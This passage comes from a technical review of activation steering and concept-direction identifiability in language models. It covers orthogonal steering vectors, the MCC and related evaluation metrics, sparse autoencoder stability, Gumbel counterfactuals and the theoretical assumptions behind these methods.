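Many directions would change a trait score by about the same amount even if the Jacobian had no null space. Let $g$ be the gradient of the score. Steering weakly along $v$ with strength $\alpha$ changes the score by about $\alpha\,g\cdot v$, so we can add any vector orthogonal to $g$ to $v$ without changing this estimate. In a model with $d$ dimensions, these vectors form a $(d-1)$-dimensional space. When $d$ is large, a random vector is also usually nearly orthogonal to $g$.

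Another experiment compared mean differences with steering vectors based on principal components. Both had similar effects on the traits, although the cosines between them ranged from −0.54 to 0.32. This is a better test than adding a short random vector, because the two directions are clearly different. But when the cosine is −0.54, the second vector has a component opposite to the first. If the rest of it were in the null space, it would steer the wrong way. The null-space argument alone therefore can't explain the similar effects.

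They could also be similar because neither vector affected the scores much. In an earlier version of the paper, which covered three traits, random orthogonal vectors used on their own achieved 95–100% of the steering vector's efficacy. There is no reason to expect a random vector to make text more formal or polite, so probably none of the vectors changed the scores much. The earlier version also describes differences of up to about 0.022 in formality as less than 2.5%, which implies formality scores of roughly 0.9 on a scale that ends at 1. If the unsteered text scored about the same, steering had little room to raise the scores.

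The earlier version also repeated the orthogonal test with vectors extracted from four kinds of prompt, including medical and legal topics, emails and tweets, and ethical dilemmas. Across 24 combinations of model, trait and prompt type, Cohen's $d$ ranged from 0.21 to 0.63, always above the threshold of 0.2 that Venkatesh and Kurapath had set for equivalence. They still take the results as evidence that the equivalence persists.

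### Hundreds of vectors that write code

An experiment that searched for alternative vectors, instead of drawing them at random, gives stronger evidence that different directions can produce the same behaviour. *I found >800 orthogonal "write code" steering vectors* (Jacob G-W, 2024) started with a vector that made Qwen1.5-1.8B-Chat answer in Python code. An unsupervised method had found this vector, without contrastive pairs, by looking for additions at layer 8 that cause large changes at layer 16.

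He then used gradient descent to train a new vector at layer 8 to reproduce the original's average activation at layer 16. After every step, he removed any component along the original vector or the new vectors already found, which kept the vector he was training at right angles to all of them. He repeated this until the search produced only vectors close to zero.

The model has 2,048 dimensions, and the search found 1,558 vectors before they began to shrink to zero. Most of the first 800 or so made the model write code, even when it was asked about building a bomb (for example, it might write a Python class called "Bomb"). Later vectors increasingly made the model refuse that question or answer it normally. For about the first 700 vectors, the model's next-token probabilities on the question were very close to those under the original vector.

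The new vectors needed a length of about 20, compared with 7 for the original. The ones he scaled down to 7 stopped producing code.

The null-space argument is a simple explanation, but it does not match what happened when Jacob G-W averaged the vectors. If layers 9 to 16 acted like a matrix $J$, vectors with the same effect would differ only by vectors in its null space. $Jv_i$ would be the same for every vector $v_i$, and therefore also for their average. Instead, with the average of the first 20 vectors, the model refused the request and wrote no code, and the average of the first two produced code only some of the time.

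Averaging $n$ orthogonal vectors of length 20 gives a vector of length $20/\sqrt n$, or about 4.5 for 20 vectors. The averages produced code again when they were scaled back up to the original length. The effect therefore depends on length in a way that a matrix can't reproduce.

Another suggestion was that there is one true code direction, and each vector contains a small component of it. The squared cosines between a fixed direction and any set of orthogonal vectors add up to at most 1, so if 800 such vectors have equal cosines, each cosine is at most $1/\sqrt{800}$, or about 0.035. For a vector of length 20, that gives a component of about 0.7. The original vector, with a length of 7, would need a cosine of only 0.1 to have the same component. The suggestion is therefore geometrically possible, but if only this component mattered, the unscaled averages should have worked, because averaging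 preserves it.

Jacob G-W also suggested that the model might represent common features such as code redundantly, in several orthogonal directions, so that it can combine them with many other features. He expected rarer behaviours to have fewer vectors, and the next-token probabilities at first seemed to confirm this. But when he looked at the text itself, he found roughly 800 vectors each for writing like an alien species and for posing science problems.

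The other possibility is that the vectors exploit activations that the model never encounters in normal use. The vectors' length supports this explanation, but he considered their success on other prompts evidence against it.

A more general explanation is that the layers in between are nonlinear and can turn orthogonal inputs into nearly identical outputs, and the search was designed to find such inputs. This explains how the vectors can exist, but not why there are so many. The experiment still shows that hundreds of successful steering vectors need not share a direction.

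### What activation differences can still determine

Good steering results for one trait therefore don't single out one direction. Measuring more behaviours can narrow the candidates. At the last layer, for example, Park and colleagues' definition requires a direction to leave the odds for every separable concept unchanged, and with enough such concepts only one direction meets the requirement. Most steering experiments measure far fewer behaviours than this would take.

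Activation differences may still determine the direction even though outputs do not. Venkatesh and Kurapath assume that the researcher can observe activations at the chosen layer, but their test for equivalence compares only outputs. In the three-dimensional example, suppose the average difference between the two sides of the pairs is $(1,0,1)$. The vector $(1,0,-1)$ has the same effect on the output, but we can see from the activations that its third coordinate has the wrong sign.

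More generally, suppose we look for the vector $w$ that best matches the differences $\Delta h_i$. With $v$ as the mean difference,

$$\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\|\Delta h_i-w\|^2 = \frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\|\Delta h_i-v\|^2+\|v-w\|^2$$

The error is smallest only at $w = v$. Adding a null-space vector to $v$ increases the error by the square of that vector's length, even if the output stays the same. Braun found that separate samples of the same kind of pair also tend to give nearly the same mean difference. This agreement includes any part of the mean difference that the output ignores.

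If the activation changes along a coordinate whenever the concept changes, that coordinate belongs to the model's representation of the concept, even if later layers don't use it. A researcher who wants to know only what influences the output could reasonably leave out a coordinate that later layers don't use, and so may find a different vector in the same model than a researcher who wants to describe the whole representation.

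Whether the mean difference is also the concept direction depends on what else changes within the pairs. Joshi and colleagues prove a guarantee for sparse shifts under conditions on the pairs and on how the model represents concepts. None of these conditions involve the output, so a null space doesn't affect the guarantee.

One of those conditions is that the directions of the varying concepts are linearly independent. If they aren't, the differences are ambiguous in another way. Suppose three concepts have the directions $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(1,1)$. A difference of $(1,1)$ could mean that the third concept changed or that the first two changed together. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) concludes that when one difference vector fits several mixtures of concepts, we can't determine from it whether steering will help the target concept more than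 it disturbs the others.

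## How recovery of a concept direction is measured

The true concept directions of a language model are unknown, so researchers check a computed direction indirectly. They can run the method on data whose concepts they chose and compare its output with those concepts. They can also test whether the direction behaves as the right one should, for example whether steering with it changes only its own concept.

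### Matching learned coordinates to known concepts

When the concepts are known, the usual score is the mean correlation coefficient (MCC). *Who Guards the Guardians?* (Joshi, Saulus and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 62 papers on causal representation learning and a neighbouring field, and found that 25 used MCC, far more than used any other score.

The inputs are the values of $d$ known concepts $c_i$ and of the learned coordinates $\hat c_j$ for the same set of texts. The MCC is the average absolute correlation under the best one-to-one assignment $\pi$ of coordinates to concepts:

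$$\mathrm{MCC} = \frac{1}{d}\,\max_{\pi}\sum_{i=1}^{d}\big|\mathrm{corr}(c_i,\hat c_{\pi(i)})\big|$$

Suppose gender $g$ and language $l$ are uncorrelated with variance 1, and a method returns $\hat c_1 = g + \tfrac12 l$ and $\hat c_2 = \tfrac12 g + l$. The correlations are:

| | $\hat c_1$ | $\hat c_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | 0.89 | 0.45 |
| Language | 0.45 | 0.89 |

Matching gender with $\hat c_1$ and language with $\hat c_2$ gives an average of 0.89, and the other assignment gives 0.45, so the MCC is 0.89. Despite this high score, the direction that goes with $\hat c_1$ is a multiple of $a_g - \tfrac12 a_l$, so steering along it makes a text more feminine and, by half as much, less French. The sparse shift autoencoder also scored 0.89 on word pairs that mix gender and language. Its directions may separate the two concepts much better than these do, but we can't tell from the score alone.

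### When the scores mislead

The MCC gets worse at detecting mixtures when the concepts are correlated. If gender and language have correlation $\rho$, the score of the code above is

$$\frac{1+\tfrac12\rho}{\sqrt{1.25+\rho}}$$

At $\rho = 0.8$ this is 0.98, although the code is just as mixed as before. The value never falls below 0.87 for any $\rho$. Joshi and colleagues derived the general formula and tested several scores on codes built directly from known concepts, so training error could not affect the results. Mixed codes had MCCs as high as 0.97.

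One way to avoid this problem is to regress each learned coordinate on all the known concepts together. For $\hat c_1$, the coefficients are 1 and ½ unless the concepts are perfectly correlated, which shows that the coordinate mixes two concepts.

The MCC can also be high when most concepts are missing. If a code contains one concept out of ten and nothing else, the score is 1, because Joshi and colleagues average only over the matched pairs. Dividing by all ten concepts would give 0.1.

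A representation can also get a low MCC when it keeps all the information about the concepts. For example, if a method represents each concept by two coordinates, its sine and its cosine, the two together determine the concept, but neither correlates perfectly with it, and the MCC is about 0.85. With ten coordinates per concept, the MCC drops to about 0.65, even though no information is missing.

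Even noise can score well in small samples, because the matching picks out the largest chance correlations. A random code with half as many coordinates as samples had an MCC of 0.83. Joshi and colleagues treat a ratio of coordinates to samples above 0.1 as a warning sign, and note that a model with 4,096 dimensions and a few hundred samples far exceeds it. This seems too pessimistic, because their own approximation for the score of noise, $\sqrt{2\ln m/n}$ with $m$ coordinates and $n$ samples, gives only about 0.24 for 4,096 coordinates and 300 samples. The values they list for the approximation correspond to $m = 10$, which would mean that the score of 0.83 came from only 20 samples. However, the approximation underestimates the scores they observed, so it is safest to follow their advice and score a random code of the same size on the same number of samples.

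Other scores have different weaknesses. $R^2$, the share of the concepts' variance that a regression on the code explains, is robust to correlated concepts and to noise. But it equals 1 for any invertible mixture, so it can test only identifiability up to a linear map. DCI disentanglement measures whether each coordinate helps predict only one concept. When the concepts are correlated, it falls close to zero even for moderately mixed codes, so they are hard to distinguish from useless codes. But the score of a mixed code rose from about 0.42 to 0.80 as the number of coordinates per concept grew from 1.5 to 10.

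All these tests used continuous concepts. Many concepts that researchers look for in language models have only two values, which the analysis doesn't cover.

### High correlation without selective steering

Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, tested whether good correlational scores predict clean steering. They generated sentences from a grammar and labelled each for voice, tense, sentiment and domain (news, science, fantasy or other). They trained several kinds of sparse autoencoder on activations from Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B. Most learned features responded to only one concept, but each concept was spread over about ten features.

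For each concept value, such as past tense, they took the feature that correlated best with it, set that feature to five times its maximum activation, and used a probe on the last layer to measure the change $\Delta_j$ in the log-odds of every value $j$. The selectivity of the feature for value $i$ is

$$\frac{|\Delta_i|}{\sum_{j}|\Delta_j|}$$

where the sum covers only the values of other concepts. A selectivity of 1 means that the unwanted changes add up to as much as the intended one. Average selectivity ranged from 0.25 to 0.84, depending on the model, the autoencoder and how strongly two of the concepts were correlated in training. For the sparse shift autoencoder on Gemma with weak correlation, it was 0.37, so the unwanted changes added up to roughly 2.7 times the intended one. Spread over seven to nine other values, that is about a third of the intended change for each. The score therefore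 depends on how many concepts one measures as well as on how clean the feature is.

Steering with two features at once changed the log-odds by almost exactly the sum of their separate effects, so the features did not interfere with one another. Each feature had several effects, which an analysis of correlations had not revealed.

### Agreement between training runs

When the concepts aren't known, we can train the same method several times from different random starting points and compare the directions it finds. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 sparse autoencoders on the same GPT-2 activations. They counted a feature as reappearing in another run if that run contained a direction whose cosine similarity to it was at least 0.7. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. Many features reappeared in nearly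 every run, and a smaller group in almost none.

The share of stable features depends heavily on the settings. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that about 64% of features were stable at a sparsity level of 64, about 56% at 128 and almost none at 256. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025) compared two runs on Llama 3 8B and found that they shared only 30% of their features.

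Disagreement between runs shows that the data and the method don't determine a unique set of directions, but the runs may still have found the same structure. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the unstable features of different runs spanned much the same subspace. On artificial data with known features, the autoencoders also recovered the right subspace but not the individual directions. This resembles identifiability up to a linear map, where the axes can differ from run to run.

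Agreement between runs is limited evidence that they recovered the concept direction. A cosine threshold of 0.7 allows an angle of up to about 46°. If the gender and language directions are perpendicular and equally long, the mixed direction $a_g - \tfrac12 a_l$ has a cosine of 0.89 with the gender direction, so the two would count as the same feature. Runs can also agree because they share a bias, just as mean differences from separate samples share any constant off-target shift.

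### New pairs and new domains

A researcher who can write clean pairs for one concept can hold some out, average their differences, and compute the cosine between that average and the direction being tested. The steering evaluation of the sparse shift autoencoder similarly compared the autoencoder's directions with held-out differences.

The average matters because single differences are noisy. If the target change has length 1 and a pair's incidental changes have a combined length of 2 at right angles to it, even a perfect direction has a cosine of only 0.45 with that pair's difference.

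A high cosine can also be misleading, because the held-out pairs may contain the same off-target change as the original pairs. In the earlier formality example, the mean difference was $(1, 0.6)$. If formality instead fell by 0.6 in the held-out pairs, their mean difference would be $(1, -0.6)$ and the cosine would be only 0.47. Held-out pairs are therefore most useful when they are constructed differently from the original pairs.

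Transfer tests apply the same idea to whole domains. For example, the sparse shift autoencoder's English-to-French direction carried over from professions to household objects. Success makes it less likely that the direction depends on something specific to the first domain, but any difference that accompanies the concept in both domains would also transfer.

Failure is harder to interpret. In their position paper on causality, Joshi and colleagues list reports of probes failing and steering vectors becoming miscalibrated on unfamiliar data. In such cases, the direction may have contained a shortcut. They also raise the possibility that the concept occupies several dimensions, and that each dataset reveals the direction that varies most within it. Two datasets could then give different directions without either direction being simply wrong.

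### Scoring what else changes

Steering tests are more informative when they score other concepts as well as the target. *Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment* (2026) asks a judge whether steered text emphasises the target value more than unsteered text does, then asks the same about each of the other values. The net steering effect is the percentage of cases in which emphasis on the target increased, minus the average percentage for the other values. If steering increased emphasis on the target in 80% of cases and on the other values in an average of 70%, the net effect would be 10 percentage points. A large side effect on one value can still be hidden in the average if the effects on the others are small.

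*Steering Vectors for Competing Ethical Frameworks Are Interchangeable* (2026) uses a rival concept as the control. It scores every response for both ethical frameworks and compares the two frameworks' vectors. This comparison is stricter than one with a random vector because the two vectors come from instructions that differ only in the framework they name. If both vectors raise the target framework's score equally, they may be promoting moral language in general. As the title indicates, the vectors were interchangeable.

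Broader test suites measure whether steering damages the model in general. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) measures language quality, general abilities, and safety and reliability alongside the target, using up to 500 concepts. A drop in mathematical ability is a good reason not to use a vector, but it doesn't show which other concept the vector contains.

At the last layer, we can define off-target change precisely. In their work on dual steering, Park and colleagues add up the probabilities within each counterfactual pair, such as "father" and "mother", and keep a separate entry for each neutral word. Ideal steering moves probability within the pairs without changing these totals. In the earlier example, steering reduced the total for "father" and "mother" from 0.76 to 0.67. The test needs a complete list of pairs, so it works best for concepts that single words express.

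Steering strength complicates all of these tests. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) compared a steering vector at its conventional strength with the same vector scaled down to the size of the activation change that occurs naturally. The conventional vector was much larger and changed the answers of both models tested, while the scaled-down one had almost no effect. Inserting the model's own target activation at that one layer also had almost no effect, so a weak result at natural strength doesn't show that the direction is wrong. Even when steering succeeds at high strength, the model may not normally use the direction in this way.

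### Repeating a text with the same random choices

Comparing steered with unsteered text is also difficult because a model picks its words partly at random, so even two samples from the same unsteered model would differ. *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation from Language Models* (Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues, 2024) removes this source of variation by reusing the same random choices for both texts.

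The method separates the noise in sampling from the rest of the calculation. At each step, the model adds an independent random number to every token's score and selects the token with the highest total. If the random numbers follow a Gumbel distribution, a standard distribution for the largest of many values, the selected tokens have exactly the softmax probabilities. For an existing text, the method draws noise values that would have led the original model to generate it. It then runs the altered model with the same noise, which gives a version of what that model would have generated.

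They tested this on GPT2-XL and LLaMA3-8b, using the first five words of 500 Wikipedia sentences as prompts and continuations of up to 25 tokens. The alterations included steering towards honesty, steering from male to female, and editing a single fact, such as changing the Louvre's location to Rome. Most of the prompts are unrelated to these alterations, so the text should have stayed nearly the same.

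The fact edits were the most precise, but even they changed the text by 10–15%, measured by edit distance. Steering had wider effects. In one biography, steering GPT2-XL towards female changed an assistant professor's department from education to microbiology and immunology.

Edit distance exaggerates the size of side effects, because one different word early in a continuation can change everything after it. In five examples from an edit that moved koalas to New Zealand, four continuations were unchanged and the fifth placed a species in Switzerland instead of Mexico. Edit distance is therefore better for detecting side effects than for measuring their size.

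The result also depends on how we assume the model uses its random numbers. We could instead lay the token probabilities end to end between 0 and 1 and draw one number. Suppose steering raises "queen" from 0.2 to 0.4 and lowers "king" and "friend" from 0.4 to 0.3 each. With the words in that order, a draw of 0.65 gives "friend" before steering and "king" afterwards, although steering reduced both equally. Gumbel noise rules out such switches. Ravfogel and colleagues show that if sampling adds independent noise from one distribution to every score, only Gumbel noise produces the model's token probabilities, but they acknowledge that other sampling mechanisms are possible. These mechanisms all give the same probabilities, so we can't tell which is right from the model's output.

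### Which evidence supports which claim

*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, a position paper by Joshi and colleagues, distinguishes three levels of evidence, using refusal as an example.

If activations at some layer predict whether a model will refuse, this association shows that the layer contains information about refusal, but not that the model uses it. The MCC, cosine similarities and agreement between runs also show only association.

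If using a vector to change the activations changes how often the model refuses, that is evidence that the intervention can control refusal on the prompts tested. It doesn't show that the vector is the model's own refusal variable, or that it will work against new jailbreaks. For the stronger claim, Joshi and colleagues would want the vector to transfer, affect only the intended concept, and combine predictably with the model's other computations.

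A counterfactual claim is about one particular case, such as that this jailbroken prompt would have led to a refusal if the activation had been different. For next-token probabilities, rerunning the same prompt with the changed activation seems to be enough to test the claim, since nothing else varies. For sampled text, we also have to hold the sampling noise fixed, as Ravfogel and colleagues do. Joshi and colleagues, however, treat it as an open question when such an edit amounts to a true counterfactual.

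Even a successful intervention doesn't make a direction unique, as the hundreds of orthogonal code-writing vectors showed.

| Test | What it can refute | What it cannot confirm |
|---|---|---|
| MCC with known concepts | That each concept has a coordinate closely correlated with it | That the coordinates are unmixed |
| Agreement between runs | That the data and method determine unique directions | That the shared directions represent single concepts |
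| Cosine with held-out differences | That the direction matches the average change in new pairs | That only the target changed in those pairs |
| Transfer to a new domain | That the direction works equally well in both domains | That it contains nothing else common to both |
| Off-target output scores | That steering changes only the target | That unmeasured concepts stay the same |
| Gumbel counterfactuals | That an alteration leaves unrelated text unchanged | What the model would have written under another sampling mechanism |

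## Whether the assumptions fit language models as they are trained

The earlier theorems together depend on eight main assumptions about the model, its training and the texts in the pairs. No theorem requires all eight, so some results still hold when an assumption fails.

### Exact predictions

Liu and colleagues assume that training has succeeded completely, so that the model's next-token probabilities are the true ones. The theorem that two models share their representations up to a linear map rests on a weaker assumption, that the two models make exactly the same predictions, even if these are wrong.

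In *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions*, Izzo (2026) measured how far the Pythia models are from meeting the first condition. If a text occurs 1,000 times in the training data and "queen" follows it 300 times, the training loss is lowest when the model gives "queen" a probability of 0.3. Izzo compared the models' probabilities with such frequencies on a sample of texts balanced by length and frequency. For 20% of the texts, the match was almost perfect, with a total variation distance of at most 0.0056. For the rest, the distance varied widely and was sometimes close to the maximum of 1.

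Most of the largest gaps aren't evidence that the models are wrong. The median text in the worst tenth occurred only twice in the data, so its frequencies are poor estimates of the true probabilities. The more worrying cases are common texts that many different words can follow. One of these, a fragment of Java code that stops just before a variable name, occurs 14,151 times, but the distance was still 0.79 for the 12-billion-parameter model. Agreement generally improved with size and training, so larger models are probably closer to the data, but the theorem requires exact equality.

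The models' finite width was not the main obstacle on a sample of about 84,000 texts, though a larger collection might need more dimensions. Width could matter because a model of width $d$ can only produce a table of log-probabilities with rank at most $d+1$, as *Lost in Backpropagation* (2026) shows, and the true table may have a higher rank. Izzo tested this by fitting free context representations and token vectors of width 2,560 directly to the frequencies after these texts. They matched the frequencies far better than any of the trained models did.

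A softmax can't produce a probability of exactly zero, so a model can't exactly match a true distribution that contains zeros. If a text has probability zero, its true next-token distribution is undefined. Researchers write many contrastive prompts for a specific experiment, and these prompts may never have appeared in the training data. In that case, the model's predictions depend on how training on other texts generalises.

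### Nearly equal predictions

*When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* proves that two models can make nearly equal predictions without having nearly equivalent representations. It constructs models that sort texts into clusters, with one token clearly the most likely in each cluster. The second model arranges the clusters and their token vectors in a different order, so that no linear map turns one set of representations into the other. Lengthening the token vectors makes both models give more probability to the same top tokens, and the tokens on which their predictions differ become too unlikely to add much to the KL divergence. As the length grew from 3 to 18, the KL divergence fell from 0.89 to 0.0001, but the mean canonical correlation between the representations never rose above 0.001.

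An example with four tokens shows the cause. Suppose that after some text both models give "queen" nearly all the probability. The first model gives "reine" a probability of $10^{-4}$ and "roi" $10^{-8}$, and the second swaps these two probabilities. The KL divergence between the models is only about 0.0009, but the log-odds of "reine" against "roi" are 9.2 in the first and −9.2 in the second. The English pair ("queen" and "king") therefore favors the feminine word in both models, while the French pair does so only in the first.

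*When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* also found a rearrangement of this kind in two image classifiers trained in the same way. One placed trucks between cars and ships, and the other placed them between cars and horses. Their test losses were nearly equal, at 1.19 and 1.18, but their mean canonical correlation was 0.55. This shows that models can perform equally well without having similar representations. The theorem makes a stronger point about models whose distributions are close, which this example does not illustrate because the KL divergence between the classifiers was above 1.1.

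An approximate theorem does exist for a different measure of closeness. Nielsen and colleagues use the logit distance $D$. To compute it, we centre each model's scores on zero for every text, add up the squared differences between the two models over all tokens, average over texts and take the square root. For two models of width $d$,

$$\text{mean canonical correlation} \ge 1 - \frac{D^2}{d\,\mu}$$

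where $\mu$ is the variance of the first model's scores in the weakest of the $d$ directions that they span. If $D$ is small enough, the representations must be close to linearly related. They also prove that a concept that is linear in one model is then approximately linear in the other.

Training minimises a loss based on KL divergence, which limits $D$ only weakly. If neither model gives any token a probability below $\tau$, then $D^2$ is at most $4(\ln\tau)^2/\tau$ times the KL divergence. With 32,000 tokens, a KL divergence of 0.001 and $\tau = 10^{-10}$, the bound allows a typical error of about 800 in every score. Nielsen and colleagues show that the bound can't be improved, except by logarithmic factors.

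They also show that concepts can disappear in practice. They trained a teacher model to recognise both the species of birds in images and an attribute such as crest colour. A student trained to match the teacher's species probabilities under KL divergence identified species with 93% accuracy, compared with the teacher's 91%. A linear classifier could read the attribute from the teacher's representation with 92% accuracy, but from the student's with only 6% (guessing would give 3%). When they trained a student to match the teacher's scores instead, the classifier could read the attribute with 75% accuracy.

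These were small image models, and Nielsen and colleagues have not tested language models. Language models may be less vulnerable, because many texts have several plausible next words and the training loss depends on the odds between them. But Izzo's results suggest that models fit such texts worst. Among common texts, the gap tended to be larger when the next word was less predictable, with a rank correlation of 0.81 in the largest model.

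*Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning* provides some direct evidence from language models by comparing two separately trained copies of Pythia-160M. The best linear map from one to the other left an average error of 13% of the diameter of the representation space. The paper calls this alignment excellent, but a pair of image autoencoders in the same comparison had an error of less than 4%. For Pythia, a rotation with a change of scale did almost as well, leaving an error of 15%. Training may therefore favour some coordinate systems over others, as the earlier discussion of angles suggested it might, but with an error this large, individual directions could still differ considerably.

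### Diversity

The same theorem and the derivation by Liu and colleagues both require the diversity condition, which is the easiest assumption to defend. Models usually have far more tokens than it requires, and anyone with access to the weights can check whether the token-vector differences span the space by subtracting one token's vector from the rest and computing the singular values of the resulting matrix. They can check the context representations in the same way, using a large sample of texts.

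*Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models* (2025) and *Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank* (2025) both describe low rank as a property of real models. This is compatible with diversity, which only requires the scores for the next token to reach a rank equal to the model's width, the highest rank they can have. A rank can be that high and still be low compared with the enormous number of possible texts and continuations.

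In GPT-2 and Pythia, the differences between context representations fall one dimension short of spanning the space. The last step before scoring in these models is layer normalisation, which subtracts the average of the activation's entries and then rescales and shifts each entry by a learned amount, so every context representation satisfies the same linear equation. This breaks the version of the condition in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, which requires the differences to span the space. It usually doesn't break the version that Marconato and colleagues use, which concerns the representations themselves. Llama models don't subtract the average, so they don't have this problem.

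A more serious concern is that a direction can count towards the rank but hardly affect the predictions. With $d = 4{,}096$ and $D = 1$, the bound above guarantees a mean canonical correlation of at least 0.9998 if the weakest direction has a variance of 1. If that variance is 0.0001, the bound is negative and guarantees nothing. If the diversity assumption fails outright, the results of Marconato and colleagues still apply to the part of the space that affects predictions.

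### From the final layer to the middle

The results about training concern only the last layer, whereas steering usually happens at a middle one. Joshi and colleagues' guarantee for sparse shifts can apply at any layer because it takes the representation as given. If $z = Ac$ holds at layer 15 and the pairs meet the other conditions, the guarantee holds there too.

*Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning* gives an approximate theorem for intermediate layers. Suppose that two models have the same outputs, and that in both, the layers after the chosen one stretch or shrink small distances by a factor of at most $1+L$. Then the two models' activations at the chosen layer are the same up to a rotation, reflection and translation, with an error proportional to $\sqrt{2L+L^2}$.

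If the later layers preserve distances perfectly, $L$ is zero and so is the error. This would be a stronger result than the one for the last layer, because rotations preserve angles and a general matrix does not. But the guarantee weakens quickly as $L$ grows. The square root is 0.14 when $L$ is 0.01, and 0.46 when $L$ is 0.1.

The paper acknowledges that the condition on distances is hard to test. The available measurements suggest language models are far from meeting it. Llama 3.1 8B had a very low effective rank across its full depth, so its later layers must magnify changes in a few directions much more than changes in others. The theorem is more useful for networks regularised to preserve distances.

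### Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

Most steering experiments use chat models, which receive further training after the initial training on text. Hong notes that instruction tuning and preference optimisation change the distribution that the model is supposed to match. How much this matters depends on the theorem and the type of training.

The theorem about models with equal predictions also holds for chat models, since its proof uses only the softmax. It doesn't apply to a chat model paired with its base model, because their predictions differ. It gives no reason to expect a direction from one to work in the other, so this has to be tested.

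The derivation by Liu and colleagues depends on how the text arose. Instruction tuning on example conversations is still next-token prediction, so one could apply the derivation to the distribution of those conversations. Reinforcement learning is different. A common version maximises a reward $r$ minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence from the starting model. For a response of one token, the best probabilities then satisfy

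$$\log\frac{P(y\mid x)}{P(y'\mid x)} = \log\frac{P_0(y\mid x)}{P_0(y'\mid x)} + \frac{r(x,y)-r(x,y')}{\beta}$$

where $P_0$ is the starting model. Suppose that after a dangerous request the starting model prefers "Sure" to "Sorry" at odds of 3 to 1. If "Sorry" earns 2 more points of reward and $\beta$ is 0.5, the log-odds fall by 4 and the odds become about 1 to 18. The drop comes from the reward, and a reward need not reflect the concepts that generated the original text. If $\beta$ is close to zero, nearly all the probability goes to the response with the highest reward. The odds between the other responses then hardly affect the training objective, which is the situation where nearly equal predictions guarantee the least.

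Izzo studies only base models, citing evidence that later training mostly makes good answers more likely and adds few new abilities. Even if that is right, making an answer more likely changes the log-odds. Liu and colleagues found the same match between concept directions and classifiers in DeepSeek-R1 models, which were trained either with reinforcement learning or to imitate a model that was. Linear structure can evidently survive such training, although the theorem doesn't explain why.

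### Linearity

The guarantee for sparse shifts and the interpretation of the mean difference both assume $z = Ac$. The days of the week are the best-known difficulty for this assumption. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024) found that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B arrange them in a circle, and that Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use such circles to answer questions that require adding days or months.

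Suppose we want a direction for "one day later" and collect the seven pairs from Monday/Tuesday to Sunday/Monday. If the days are evenly spaced points on a circle, each difference points about 51° away from the one before. Added together, the seven differences return to the starting point, so their average is exactly zero and gives no direction, even though the pairs differ only in the target concept.

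We could restore linearity by giving each day its own concept, with the value 1 for that day and 0 for the others. Then $z = Ac$ holds for any arrangement of the seven points. But going from Monday to Tuesday now changes two concepts, by −1 and +1. Since the changes always add up to zero, the shifts span only six of the seven dimensions, and Joshi and colleagues require them to span all seven. Treating one day as a baseline fixes this, but the directions then depend on which day we choose.

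In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) argue that steering should follow such curves. They gave Llama 3.1 8B simple questions, such as which day comes four days after Monday, and averaged the layer-28 activations for each answer. They fitted one smooth curve through these averages and another through the model's average output probabilities. The table shows how strongly distances in activation space correlated with distances along the output curve.

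| Concept | Distance along the activation curve | Straight-line distance |
|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.99 | 0.89 |
| Months | 0.89 | 0.53 |
| Letters | 0.999 | 0.71 |
| Ages | 0.999 | 0.36 |

Moving the activation along the curve from one day to another shifted the probability through the days in between. Moving it in a straight line made the probability jump between days that aren't neighbours, and sometimes made unrelated words more likely than any single day.

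This is good evidence that a straight line is the wrong path for these concepts, but weaker evidence against difference vectors, because both paths start and end at the same two points. Adding the full difference between Tuesday and Friday still turns Tuesday into Friday. Problems arise when only part of the vector is added, or when the same vector is added to a text about Sunday.

The parts of the curve between days may not mean much. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, studied the same circle by changing activations at layer 2 of the same model. As they moved around it at constant speed, the output changed little near each day and quickly between days. The later layers were also least sensitive to small changes at seven places, one for each day. Changing the activations at layer 28 gave a smoother response, which may partly explain the difference from the earlier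 results.

Gupta and colleagues also tested whether the gaps between days on the circle represent anything. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* had concluded that the circles respect a continuous notion of time. If so, "late on Monday" should lie between Monday and Tuesday. They found shifts in that direction, but of at most 6.3°, while neighbouring days are 44° to 60° apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size. Moving activations along the circle barely changed the hour that the model predicted, whereas moving them in a direction outside the circle changed it by one to two hours. Activations from about 33,000 excerpts of ordinary web text also clustered at the seven days and left the gaps empty.

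So the weekdays look like seven separate values that lie on a circle. This fits the account with one concept per day better than it fits a continuous curve, but it doesn't mean that the day of the week has a single direction.

*The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* objects only to the requirement that independent concepts be orthogonal. It still treats concepts as fixed directions, so it threatens $z = Ac$ less than its title suggests. It defines an axis as the direction of the difference between a text and a version of it that expresses the target concept. Each concept's contribution splits into a part along the axis and a part perpendicular to it. The paper argues that the perpendicular part of a steering vector can help or hinder the target concept, depending on the text, and that we can estimate its size but not predict whether it will help. It reports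 the predicted pattern for 100 concepts in several models.

The contributions add up to the axis vector by definition, so their perpendicular parts always cancel. This makes the cylinder mostly a way of describing vectors. The evidence comes from how much the effect of steering varies between texts, but nonlinear later layers would also cause such variation. Giving up orthogonality affects the theory of Park and colleagues but not the guarantee for sparse shifts, which doesn't assume it.

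Linearity may still hold locally. Any smooth function is close to linear over small enough changes, so pairs drawn from similar texts could share a direction even if that direction changes gradually from one kind of text to another. We can test this by computing the direction separately in several narrow domains and comparing the results. The argument is weaker for weekdays, where Gupta and colleagues found that the model jumps from one day to the next, with no small changes in between.

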